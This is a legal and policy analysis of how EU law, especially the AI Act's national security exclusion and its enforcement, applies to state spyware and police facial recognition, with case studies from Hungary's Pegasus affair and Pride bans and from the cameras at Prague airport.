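EU law applied to phone records because governments needed phone companies' help to get them. Spyware lets governments collect data without that help. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without any action by its owner, read its messages and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to state agencies.

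In July 2021 an international group of news outlets, including Hungary's Direkt36, reported on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's clients had apparently selected. More than 300 were Hungarian. A number's presence on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone, but Amnesty International's technicians found traces of Pegasus on several of the phones, including those of the Direkt36 journalists Szabolcs Panyi and András Szabó. The government at first refused to say whether it had the software. In November Lajos Kósa, a Fidesz MP who chaired parliament's defence committee, acknowledged that the interior ministry had bought it. He said the services had used it lawfully, with approval from a judge or the justice minister.

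On 31 January 2022 Hungary's data protection authority reported that it had found no unlawful use of the spyware. In the cases it examined, the security services had the necessary permission and a national security reason under Hungarian law. But the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) that this law let a minister approve secret surveillance of virtually anyone without sufficient independent control. The court found another violation in *Hüttl v. Hungary* (2022) because the rules had not changed. The authority could therefore find every permit valid without the public learning why the state had hacked a journalist's phone.

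The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware in March 2022. The committee could hear witnesses and visit Budapest, but it could not force ministers to testify or security services to open their files. On 15 June 2023 Parliament adopted non-binding recommendations by 411 votes to 97. It concluded that the use of spyware in Hungary had been part of a deliberate campaign against media freedom, and it called on Hungary to carry out the Strasbourg judgments and asked for a common EU definition of national security.

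Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the hacking of journalists, if the reports were true, was completely unacceptable. The Commission asked governments about their use of spyware but considered national authorities responsible for investigating individual cases. It has announced no infringement action over Pegasus.

Such an action would have been harder than one over phone records. If the services acted alone and for national security, the 2020 rulings left the case to national law and the Convention. The Commission could still reasonably have argued that spying on reporters had nothing to do with national security, and that Hungary had to prove otherwise. But Hungary could have relied on files that it refused to disclose. Vogiatzoglou thinks the episode set a bad precedent for governments that invoke national security to avoid EU oversight.

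### Police scan a march under a public order law

Suppose a government bans a march and police use live facial recognition on the people who come, to fine them. This is law enforcement, so Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act applies. The 2016 directive on police data also applies, and EDRi points out that its recitals give police activities at demonstrations as an example of what it covers. Because EU law governs the operation, the Charter applies too.

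If the government argued that the march endangers national security, it would have to explain how people who face a small fine could seriously destabilise the state. According to heise online's *Pride parades*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, said in March 2025 that Hungary's law would breach it even if Hungary invoked national security or presented Pride as a terrorist threat. The Court's definition supports her, because fear of disorder, even serious disorder, is a matter of public security, not national security.

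A real warning of an attack on the march would not change much. The Act has its own exception for terrorist threats, so police could scan for the suspected attackers with prior authorisation and the other safeguards, but they could not use the same scan to fine everyone else. If the government did not use this exception, it would find it harder to persuade a judge that it had been looking for terrorists.

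The national regulators, the national courts and the Commission could all act against the scan. A national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the exclusion applied, because the scope of an EU regulation is a question of EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights would also apply, and the judgment on the protester in the Moscow metro suggests that the scan would violate it.

### An intelligence service scans the same march

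Suppose the domestic intelligence service scans the crowd for two people it suspects of planning an attack for a foreign state. It fines nobody and deletes all other faces. The AI Act does not apply, and the Commission's guidelines give live recognition by an intelligence agency as an example of an excluded use. The service therefore needs no authorisation under Article 5 and does not have to register the system or report the scan. The same is true if a private contractor operates the cameras.

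EU law might still apply to the source of the footage, because Article 2(7) of the Act leaves data protection law intact. Vogiatzoglou argues that if the service obtains live footage from a shopping centre or a phone company, EU data protection law and the Charter apply because the data came from a private company. The rulings on phone records support this argument when a law obliges the company to hand over the footage. EU law gives almost no protection if the service uses its own cameras.

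The national security exclusion does not apply if the service runs the scan at the request of police who want to fine the marchers, because it is then acting on their behalf, which the Act defines as law enforcement. Nor does it apply if both purposes existed from the start, because the use is then not exclusively for national security. The case is harder if the service keeps the results and gives police a list of names a week later. The ban covers the use of the system, which had ended by then. The directive on police data would govern what police did with the list, but it is doubtful that Article 5 would apply to the original scan. If the police ran a second search, that would be identification after the fact, for which the Act's rules are looser and do not yet apply.

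Review would depend mostly on national law, which may assign it to a parliamentary committee, a special commission or court, or, as in Hungary, a minister. To sue, the Commission would have to show that the security purpose was false, and the evidence would be secret. The Council could still use Article 7.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no exclusion for national security. A state may interfere with private life to protect national security, but it must show that the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about phone tapping, the European Court of Human Rights held that a law on secret surveillance must make clear whom the state can watch and for how long, who approves and supervises the surveillance, and when the state must destroy the data. People also need an effective remedy. Where they have none,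 they can complain to the Court without proving that anyone watched them, which matters for marchers who cannot know whether a camera recognised them.

A law that let a minister approve the scanning of whole crowds without independent control would probably breach these standards. But the Strasbourg court cannot impose a daily penalty on a state that ignores its judgment. Governments supervise compliance jointly through the Council of Europe. In July 2026, ten years after *Szabó and Vissy*, the European Commission still listed Hungary's safeguards on secret surveillance as a concern.

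### A limit on EU power or a loophole?

The states argue first that the treaty gave the EU no responsibility for national security, so in their view Article 2(3) only restates a limit that the AI Act could not have changed. Recital 24 adds a practical reason, the "specific nature and operational needs" of this work. An intelligence service that had to register its systems and report each use would risk exposing its methods. The EU also has no intelligence service that could judge a threat, and voters will blame their own government if it misses an attack.

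The secrecy argument is only partly convincing, because the Act already lets police register sensitive systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The legislators could have created a similar arrangement for intelligence services, with a national court or commission in place of an EU body. The treaty argument is stronger, though under the Court's rulings Article 4(2) reserves less to the member states than they claim.

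Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that the exclusion conflicts with those rulings, since it also exempts private firms that work for the state. This is doubtful, because the Court held only that a government cannot invoke national security to escape an EU law that applies, not that every EU law must cover security work. Even if the legislators left some private contractors outside the AI Act, those firms must still obey data protection law where it applies.

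Critics have a stronger case when they predict that governments will stretch the term "national security". In 2018 the Spanish government refused, partly on national security grounds, to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Prabu and Wisniak report that the campaigning group Civio had to go to the Supreme Court, which ordered access in 2025. The government lost, but its refusal delayed scrutiny of a welfare program for seven years.

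Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little practical effect because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. That may be right for the Netherlands, but in a state whose government controls the courts and the supervisors, those protections are the first to weaken. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor in Brussels, added that oversight mostly begins after the violation, and that the people affected often cannot complain or do not trust that anyone will listen.

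As written, the AI Act's national security exclusion is fairly narrow, and it would not have covered the fining of people at Pride. The danger is that a government's claim to the exclusion is hard to check. Only a security service's orders and search records would show whether it was looking for a foreign agent or for the organisers of a march. The AI Act gives no EU body access to those records, so checking the claim depends on whether a national regulator or judge can demand them.

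## National AI regulators: late appointments and weak powers over police

A regulator investigating why police scanned people at a march needs the legal power to open police records and enough independence from the government to use that power. The AI Act provides much of the power, but independence depends on whom each state appoints, and most states made their appointments late.

### Which body supervises the police

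Article 70 of the Act gave each state until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify high-risk systems. These authorities must work impartially and have enough money and staff, but under Article 70 they can be part of the government. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister, and Spain chose an agency attached to a ministry.

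Article 74(8) is stricter about biometric systems used by police. The regulator for these systems must be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, set by the 2016 directive on police data. Nobody may give the regulator's members instructions. They serve for at least four years, and the state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the post. A minister cannot meet these conditions, because a prime minister can replace a minister at any time.

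Article 74(8) refers to the high-risk systems in Annex III, which lists biometric systems only "in so far as their use is permitted". A government could therefore argue that the stricter rule in Article 74(8) does not cover banned live recognition. The banned use would then have a less independent supervisor than the lawful one. A court would probably reject this reading, because the same software can serve both uses and a regulator would have to decide the case before knowing whether it had jurisdiction.

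Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality authorities, obtain documents that the Act requires companies and public bodies to keep. Originally they could ask for these documents directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, they must request the documents from that authority, which has to supply them without undue delay. These bodies keep any powers they have under other laws. For now they can request little about police systems, because most duties to document high-risk systems start only in December 2027.

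### Powers to inspect, stop and fine

The regulators' main powers come from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, which the AI Act extends to everyone who supplies or uses AI, including public authorities. Regulators can examine documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's public web page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. They can also inspect without warning and order a supplier to withdraw or recall a system. A recall can mean disabling software that a customer has already installed.

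In a dispute over live facial recognition, the most useful evidence would be the record of who searched for a face and when. The 2016 directive requires police to log the date, time and justification of each consultation of an automated system, and to show the logs to the data protection authority on request. A regulator investigating the Budapest march of June 2025 would therefore not have needed the AI Act to establish whether police matched faces while it was under way.

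In February 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used the face-search service Clearview AI without a legal basis. It also ordered the force to train its staff and, where secrecy rules allowed, to notify the people affected.

A regulator may be unable to impose such a fine, because Article 99(8) of the AI Act lets each state decide to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar rule, which states have applied differently. German federal law generally bars data protection fines on public authorities. Ireland caps them at €1 million, Sweden at 10 million kronor and Hungary at 20 million forints, about €50,000. The GDPR lets states decide "whether and to what extent" to allow fines, while Article 99(8) refers only to the extent. A state must therefore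 arguably allow some fine, but a government could reply that the extent may be zero.

An order to stop would usually be more effective than a fine, but if a police force ignores the order, the regulator has to ask a national court to help enforce it. The AI Act also has no procedure for dealing with a regulator that does nothing. If a national authority restricts an AI system and another state objects, the Commission can review the restriction, within 60 days where the case concerns a banned practice, but it has no equivalent power to review a decision not to investigate.

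### How many states appointed their regulators

On 26 June 2025, 37 days before the deadline, the European Commission sent every government a reminder signed by Roberto Viola, its senior official for digital policy. In the letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Commission asked each state to show that its regulator for police systems met the conditions in Article 74(8). According to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

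The most detailed later count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a website on the Act. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Another twelve had named one of them, published a bill or announced their plans. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Four of the nine (Italy, Hungary, Slovenia and Finland) had acted after the deadline, so at most five states had met it in full.

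*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), found that the Commission's own list was shorter. In March 2026 it had contact points for only eight states, three of them marked as awaiting final adoption. The list had no entry for Hungary or Denmark, although both had already made their appointments in law.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a more encouraging count from September. It found 41 market surveillance authorities in the 27 EU states and three neighbouring countries, and Bulgaria was the only EU state without a defined arrangement. But the database may include bodies that governments had chosen and not yet given legal powers. For example, it lists a regulator for Austria, which had appointed none in June. Also, 12 of its 72 entries lack a primary source.

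Recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus gives the late appointment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules by 16 months. Those rules include Article 26(10), which covers the use of biometric systems to identify people after the fact. Governments that had failed to appoint regulators therefore gained more time before their police had to comply with that article.

The Commission warns on its web page that it "may" open an infringement procedure against a state that has not appointed its authorities. Sixteen months after the deadline, there is no public sign that it has done so. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

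### Hungary's regulator is a minister

Hungary was only three months late in appointing its authorities. Parliament approved an implementing law, Act LXXV of 2025, on 21 October 2025, and a government decree of 31 October named the authorities. The market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Hungary* lists the central bank as the regulator for AI in financial services and the National Accreditation Authority as the notifying authority. It lists no separate regulator for police systems.

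If that is the whole arrangement, it breaches Article 74(8). Either the minister, who lacks the required independence, supervises police biometrics, or nobody does. Under Orbán, this minister sat in the same cabinet as the interior minister, who was responsible for the police, and the prime minister could dismiss both. Since August 2026, anyone has been able to complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act. In Hungary, a marcher who suspected that police had scanned the crowd would apparently have to send the complaint to a member of the government.

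The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council's tasks include monitoring AI in the public sector, but it can only advise. Its members come from public authorities, universities, research institutes and business organisations.

Hungary's National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information would be the obvious regulator for police systems, because it already supervises police data and its president serves a nine-year term. Hungary has named it only as an Article 77 body. It is the only such body on the country's list, which omits the ombudsman. Since the 2026 amendments, the authority has had to ask the minister for any documents it wants under the AI Act about a police system, but it can still demand police logs under data protection law.

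The authority might not use its powers boldly. In 2022 it found no unlawful use of Pegasus, and there is no public sign that it examined any face searches around the 2025 march. Still, naming it as the police regulator would be a clear improvement, and the new government could probably do this by amending the decree. In June 2026, a month after Péter Magyar took office, the Future of Life Institute still listed the minister in that role.

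Whether a state has appointed its AI authorities is therefore a poor guide to how well it supervises its police. The Future of Life Institute puts Hungary in its best category because it has named both authorities that Article 70 requires. Estonia was in the worst category, but its data protection authority can still inspect the police under the 2016 directive.

### How the Commission pursued missing regulators under the Digital Services Act

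The Commission has acted much faster over similar failures. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, required each state to appoint a Digital Services Coordinator and give it powers by 17 February 2024.

| Date | The Commission's step | States |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Letters of formal notice | Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia |
| 25 July 2024 | Letters of formal notice | Belgium, Croatia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
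| 16 December 2024 | Letter of formal notice | Bulgaria |
| 7 May 2025 | Decision to go to the Court of Justice | Cyprus, Czech Republic, Poland, Portugal, Spain |

The first letters went out 67 days after the deadline, and the decision to sue came after 445 days. By early December 2026, 490 days had passed since the AI Act's deadline. The number of late states does not explain the difference. Agence Europe reported that in May 2024 the Commission sent letters to 18 states that had not appointed an authority under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing that had begun to apply eight months earlier.

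The letters seem to have worked in most countries. In May 2025 the Commission took no further step against seven of the thirteen states, apparently because they had passed the missing laws or were close to doing so. Of the five it decided to sue, only Poland had not appointed a coordinator. The other four had appointed one but had not given it the necessary powers. None of the five had adopted the required rules on penalties.

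The decision to sue did not settle the matter in Poland, where the government prepared a law but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026, arguing that it would let officials censor the internet. The progress of the other four cases is unclear. Since the DSA is a regulation, a first judgment could not impose a fine.

Most of these governments were slow or lacked the votes in parliament, and few objected to having a regulator. Letters from the Commission can help here, because a willing ministry can use them to press for a law. They would help less against a government that wanted its police unsupervised. It could also appoint a loyal regulator on time, which would leave the Commission to argue about whether the regulator was independent.

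### Protecting a regulator from its government

The Commission has won that argument before, in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12). András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection commissioner in September 2008. On 1 January 2012, Orbán's government replaced his office with the present authority, ending his term almost three years early. Attila Péterfalvi became its head.

The Commission sent its first letter sixteen days later, on 17 January 2012, and went to court on 8 June. Hungary argued that it was free to reorganise its institutions. The Court of Justice agreed, but held that a reorganisation does not justify removing a supervisor before the term ends. If governments could do that, a supervisor might lose independence without receiving any instruction, because the threat of removal alone could push it into "prior compliance" with their wishes.

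The judgment came on 8 April 2014, 828 days after Jóri lost his post. Less than six months of his original term remained, and he did not return to office. The Court can move faster when it treats a case as urgent. One day before filing Jóri's case, the Commission had sued Hungary over the forced retirement of judges, and the Court decided that case within five months.

The principle should protect any data protection authority that supervises police under Article 74(8), because the 2016 directive now contains similar rules on dismissal. It would also help the Commission challenge Hungary's current arrangement. The Commission could use a published decree as evidence, so it would not need police records, and Hungary would find it hard to rebut the claim that a minister is not independent. But even a quick victory would only oblige Hungary to appoint a proper regulator, which would still have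 to decide to investigate the police.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office cannot fine a police force or order it to stop a prohibited practice. The 2026 amendments strengthened the Office's powers over companies, but only for certain AI systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

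Most face-matching software falls outside that description because it normally runs on a narrow model that does little but compare faces. National regulators therefore oversee the companies that sell such software to police, as well as the police themselves. The AI Office would be responsible if a large AI company sold police a video search tool based on its own general-purpose model, but not if a smaller firm built the tool on someone else's model.

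The AI Office has strong powers over suppliers within its remit. It can enter business premises, copy records, order the company to preserve data and make it explain how a system works. It can impose the same fines as national regulators, and it can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force compliance with its decisions. For a company with sales of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day, more than any daily penalty the Court of Justice has imposed on a member state.

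An investigation of a supplier might also lead to police records. Article 75(1c) requires the national market surveillance authority to assist when the AI Office's action "involves access to a public authority's data or AI system", which suggests the Office can sometimes see such data. However, its officials may enter only the premises of the company under investigation, and in Hungary the assisting authority would be the minister. If the company obstructs an inspection, the Office must rely on the national authorities, which may call in the police.

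The AI Office also has other priorities. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit evaluating those models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) shows that the first test of the rules concerned AI laboratories, not states or police.

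In November the detailed rules for cases against suppliers of AI systems were still in draft. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. This could matter for police technology, because a supplier's employee may be the only person outside a police force who knows how it uses a system.

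### Can pressure on suppliers stop a defiant state?

A state may be willing to ignore the EU, but its supplier usually wants to keep doing business in other member states. Whether regulators can use that interest as leverage depends on what the supplier does.

| What the supplier does | Has it broken the AI Act? | Who can act against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sells face-matching software that police run themselves | Not under the live-recognition ban, which covers only use | Nobody, on that ground |
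| Runs live recognition for the police | Yes, if no exception applies | Regulator in the defiant state |
| Sells a tool that builds face databases by untargeted scraping | Yes | Regulator in any state where it sells the tool |
| Sells a system that fails the high-risk requirements | Yes, once they apply | Regulator in any state where it sells the system |

The first row is the usual arrangement, and the law is weakest there. The second row covers a contractor that runs the cameras and matching for the police. The contractor could face the full corporate fine, because Article 99(8) limits fines only on public bodies. But the regulator closest to the case would be the national regulator of the same government that ordered the scan.

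Regulators elsewhere in the EU could start the measures in the last two rows. If a Swedish regulator found that a product itself broke the Act, it could restrict the product in Sweden and notify the other states. All of them would have to take similar action if nobody objected in time or the Commission upheld the measure. A recall could then oblige the supplier to disable systems it had already sold, which would constrain a police force that depended on the supplier's servers or licences. But the regulator would need to find a fault in the product, and the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

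Fines can be hard to enforce against a supplier with little to lose in Europe. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined the American company Clearview AI more than €90 million in total for collecting people's photos from the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it, and the authorities have had great difficulty getting it to pay.

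Companies can also refuse to sell. In June 2020, during protests against police violence in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, but other vendors kept supplying it. A European government could turn to another seller or have its own engineers adapt freely available face-matching software.

Pressure on suppliers is therefore most promising when police rent a complete service from a company with a large European business. Hungary's system is harder to disrupt this way because a state institute runs it, using templates made from photos the state already holds. Even a cooperative supplier might only be able to withhold updates and repairs.

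## Enforcement from inside the state: national courts and Prague airport's cameras

People whom police have scanned can try to enforce the ban through their own country's courts and regulators, without waiting for the Commission or the AI Office, if these national bodies are willing to rule against the state. Police in Prague switched off a live facial recognition system after years of domestic criticism. Hungary's supreme court, however, upheld bans on LGBT marches and declined to involve the Court of Justice.

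### What a person can ask for

A marcher fined after live facial recognition identified them could argue in court that Article 5 of the AI Act bans the method, and the judge would have to disregard any national law that allowed it. That might not cancel the fine, since EU law mostly lets each state decide whether its courts may use unlawfully obtained evidence. A court order to stop the scanning and delete the data would often be more useful.

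The judge may be unsure what the Act means, for instance whether identifying someone twenty minutes after filming is "real-time". Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, any court can refer such a question to the Court of Justice. The national case pauses until the Court answers, which takes about a year and a half on average. The Court can expedite urgent cases, but they still take months. In the meantime, the national judge must be able to suspend the disputed measure, as the Court held in *Factortame* (1990), a case about British fishing law.

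Lower courts can choose whether to refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice, but a court whose rulings nobody can appeal must do so unless the question is irrelevant to the case, the Court of Justice has already answered it, or the answer is beyond reasonable doubt. These exceptions come from *CILFIT* (1982).

People can also claim damages from the state. Under *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), they must show that the state broke a rule meant to give individuals rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused their loss. In 2022 the Court rejected this kind of claim over air pollution in Paris because the EU's limits on pollutants protect the general public. A government could argue that Article 5 does the same, although a ban that protects the privacy of people on camera looks much more like a rule that gives individuals rights. The 2016 directive on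 police data is a safer basis because it expressly provides for compensation, even for distress. The sums would probably be small, so damages would deter a government only if many people claimed, as when 100,000 marchers receive €100 each and cost it €10 million.

Complaining to a regulator is cheaper than going to court. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the breach did not affect them. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision. The directive on police data is stronger here too, because it lets someone whose data the police have used go to court if the data protection authority has not reported on their complaint within three months.

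One such complaint succeeded in Austria, where police had compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and investigated an innocent person. epicenter.works, the digital rights group behind the complaint, describes the case in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The authority found the police's actions unlawful. The AI Act's ban on live recognition did not apply because the police had identified the person after the fact.

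The Austrian could complain because an investigation had revealed the match. Most people in a crowd will never learn of a match. They can ask what biometric data the police hold on them, but the police may refuse to answer in order to protect their work. The data protection authority can then check on their behalf, but may tell them only that it has done so.

### Six years of live recognition at Prague airport

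Czech police began using live facial recognition at Václav Havel Airport in 2018 or 2019, depending on the account. The cameras compared people's faces with a police database. According to Radio Prague International's *Prague Airport halts facial recognition over EU AI rules*, police credited the system with 155 detentions by the end of June 2025, or about two a month.

Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group, objected in 2021 and complained to the Czech data protection office. Its lawyers argued that police could process biometric data only if a law explicitly allowed it. In EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras*, the group says that the inspection took almost four years and that it had to file a freedom of information request in the summer of 2025 to see the result.

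The office agreed with the group. According to its annual report, Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů's *Výroční zpráva 2025*, none of the provisions police relied on expressly allowed them to identify people by biometric data, so the system breached the 2016 directive. The database was also broad, covering anyone whose presence at the airport might be useful to know about for preventing or investigating crime, or for finding people.

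This finding did not oblige the police to stop, because under Czech law an inspection report cannot impose a fine or a corrective measure. The office would have had to open separate proceedings to do either. Police switched the system off on 1 August 2025, citing a change in Czech law that implemented the AI Act's requirement of court approval. They also deleted the biometric data.

The AI Act therefore seems to have been the immediate cause of the shutdown, though the campaign had made the system harder to defend. But the police acted late, because the ban had applied since 2 February and the Czech Republic had no law permitting live recognition under one of the exceptions. Iuridicum Remedium concludes that police used the system illegally for six months. That seems right, at least for the arrivals and departures halls, which anyone can enter. The police's use of the system there is a clearer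 breach of Article 5 than anything known to have happened in Hungary, and there is no public sign that the Commission acted on it.

### The court permit of December 2025

On the day the face recognition system was shut down, Expats.cz's *Czech news in brief for August 1* (2025) reported that the police called the shutdown temporary and hoped for court approval by the end of the year. The High Court in Prague gave its approval on 30 December. danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court* describes this as the first practical application of Article 5.

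The court accepted that the system interfered seriously with privacy, but found it necessary because an international airport attracts crime and ordinary recordings or border checks cannot identify suspects as quickly. It also thought additional physical checks would be more intrusive. The cameras may cover only busy points, not areas for resting or shopping, and a person must assess every match. epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026) adds that the court regarded the permit's time limit as the key safeguard against permanent, routine use. The exact period is secret, but Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports that it may be up to twelve months.

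A permit of that length is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's requirement of authorisation for each use. The court answered that the system looks only for particular people. The same is true of any search against a list, so much depends on who is on it. When the government proposed the Czech law, Iuridicum Remedium warned that virtually anyone could come under surveillance, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic*.

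In late February 2026 the system was still off and police were preparing to restart it. It is unclear whether they have done so. If the permit lasts twelve months from the court's decision, they will need a new one at the end of December 2026, and the court will then have to consider how well the system worked and what effects it had.

The campaign has achieved less against identification after the fact. Czech police can also compare photos of unknown people with about 20 million pictures from identity cards and passports. Iuridicum Remedium says that the data protection office criticised this system too, and that police kept using it.

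### The Kúria and the Pride bans

In Hungary, organisers who want to challenge a police ban on a march go straight to the supreme court, the Kúria, which has three days to decide. Its first Pride rulings concerned a march for LGBT equality, planned for 1 June 2025 to mark five years since Hungary banned legal gender recognition. The organisers later moved it to 28 June, the day of Budapest Pride. *Hungary's Pride ban* (De Groot, 2025) describes how the Kúria dealt with the organisers' requests to refer the dispute to the Court of Justice.

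| Ruling | Police ban | Reason for not referring |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | Annulled | The dispute was outside EU law |
| 11 June 2025 | Annulled | The organisers had won anyway |
| 20 June 2025 | Upheld | There was no time |

The Kúria did review the police's decisions. In the first two rulings it found that they had merely assumed the march was a successor to earlier Pride marches. It also annulled a ban on another march on 28 June, which four organisations had called to protest against the erosion of freedom of assembly (Curia of Hungary).

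But the judges would not question the law itself. On 11 June they held that courts must apply a statute as parliament wrote it, and on 20 June that they could not examine whether the ban breached the European Convention on Human Rights. XpatLoop's *Police Ban of LGBTQI March in Budapest 'Lawful', Rules Top Court* (2025) reports that they upheld that ban because the march supported the right of transgender people to change their gender and name, which might violate the assembly and child protection laws.

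In July the Kúria found that police had unlawfully missed their deadline for deciding on a march, but it still upheld the ban. In September it upheld the ban on Pécs Pride, which also commemorated victims of the Holocaust. Magyar Helsinki Bizottság lists another ruling from March 2026 and accuses the court of blindly following the old parliamentary majority and disregarding EU and international law.

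Lack of time was a poor reason not to refer a question to the Court of Justice. *The Curia's statement in respect of Decision No. Kgyk.IV.39.065/2025/6* (Curia of Hungary, 2025) presents it as established practice that the assembly law's three-day deadline leaves no room for a reference. On that reasoning, the Curia could never refer a question about a banned march. The deadline is short for a good reason, since organisers need a ruling before the event, but *Simmenthal* requires courts to disregard procedural rules that keep them from applying EU law. The Curia could have suspended the ban, let the march go ahead and referred its question.

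The Kúria's argument about the scope of EU law was more serious. No EU law regulates demonstrations as such, so the Kúria considered the dispute purely internal and held that the Charter did not apply. However, the assembly ban took its content from the 2021 child protection rules, which the Commission was already challenging under EU law. By the time of the 20 June ruling, Advocate General Ćapeta had sided with the Commission. This made it at least doubtful that the dispute was purely internal, and a top court with reasonable doubts about such a question must refer it to the Court of Justice.

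These cases were about whether marches could take place, whereas the AI Act and the directive on police data cover face matching. Someone contesting a fine based on a face match would therefore have had a clearer case under EU law. The case would also have started in a lower court, which could itself have referred the question to the Court of Justice. In *IS* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the Kúria had breached EU law by declaring a lower judge's reference unlawful. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Legislative bullying of protesters* (2025) points out that the new offence also covers marches that nobody notified, which police cannot ban in advance. For those marches, a fine might be the first thing anyone could challenge. But police fined nobody for attending the Budapest march, so no participant could bring such a case.

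### When a top court refuses to refer

A state is responsible for breaches of EU law by its courts, however independent they are, so the Commission can bring an infringement action over a court's refusal to refer a question to the Court of Justice. It first won on this ground in *Commission v France* (C-416/17). In a 2012 ruling on refunds of a tax on dividends, the Conseil d'État departed from an earlier Court of Justice judgment about a British tax without asking the Court whether the same reasoning applied in France. In October 2018 the Court held that the answer had not been obvious and that the Conseil d'État should have referred the question.

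The Commission could make a similar case against Hungary, and the Kúria's "established practice" would help because it is more than a single mistake. There is no public sign that the Commission has tried. Such an action would do little for the organisers. The French judgment came almost six years after the rulings it concerned and did not overturn them.

The organisers could instead claim damages. In *Köbler* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people harmed by its top court's manifest breach of EU law. A wrongful refusal to refer a question to the Court of Justice is one factor in deciding whether a breach is manifest. Gerhard Köbler, an Austrian professor, still lost because the Court did not consider the error in his case manifest. A Hungarian claimant would have to sue in Hungarian courts, and the case could end up before the Kúria itself.

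The European Court of Human Rights applies only light review when a national court refuses to refer a question to the EU Court of Justice. In *Dhahbi v. Italy* (2014), it found a violation because Italy's top court had given no reasons for refusing. The Kúria, by contrast, gave reasons, even if they were weak.

### What *Glukhin v. Russia* requires

That court can do more about the surveillance itself. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the case of the protester police found in the Moscow metro, it held that a state using facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and that live use requires the highest level of justification. Russia had no such justification, since Glukhin's protest was peaceful and endangered nobody. The court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression, and awarded him €9,800 plus costs.

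The judgment does not prohibit police from using facial recognition, even live. A state could still defend using it to search for a violent suspect under precise rules, but would find it much harder to defend searching for peaceful marchers, which Hungary's law allows without independent approval.

Police arrested Glukhin in August 2019, and the judgment came in July 2023. Applicants must normally use the remedies in their own country first, which can add years. Hungarian organisers would lose little time, though, because their cases start at the Kúria.

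Getting states to obey the European Court of Human Rights is a bigger problem than delay. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and passed a law against carrying out new judgments. EU members generally pay the compensation but can take years to change their laws. Around 2024, Hungary had still not fully implemented roughly three quarters of the leading judgments against it from the previous ten years, including *Szabó and Vissy*, the 2016 judgment on secret surveillance.

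### Why Prague and Budapest ended differently

It is doubtful that the Czech campaign would have worked against Orbán's government. The Czech government wanted to keep its cameras and was prepared to ask a judge, whereas Hungary's government wanted to stop the marches, and the only court that could hear the organisers treated parliament's decision as final. The campaign's success in Prague also depended on a regulator willing to find against the police, while in Hungary the AI Act's regulator is a minister.

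The Kúria's independence is open to question. In 2020, parliament elected the court's president, András Zs. Varga, against the advice of the National Judicial Council, after legal changes had made him eligible. This does not prove that the judges in the Pride cases followed instructions, and they annulled several police bans. But if judges refuse to test laws against EU law, a government with a large majority can rely on legislation instead of instructing them. It can also decide which court hears a dispute and how quickly, as Hungary's assembly law did years before the Pride ban.

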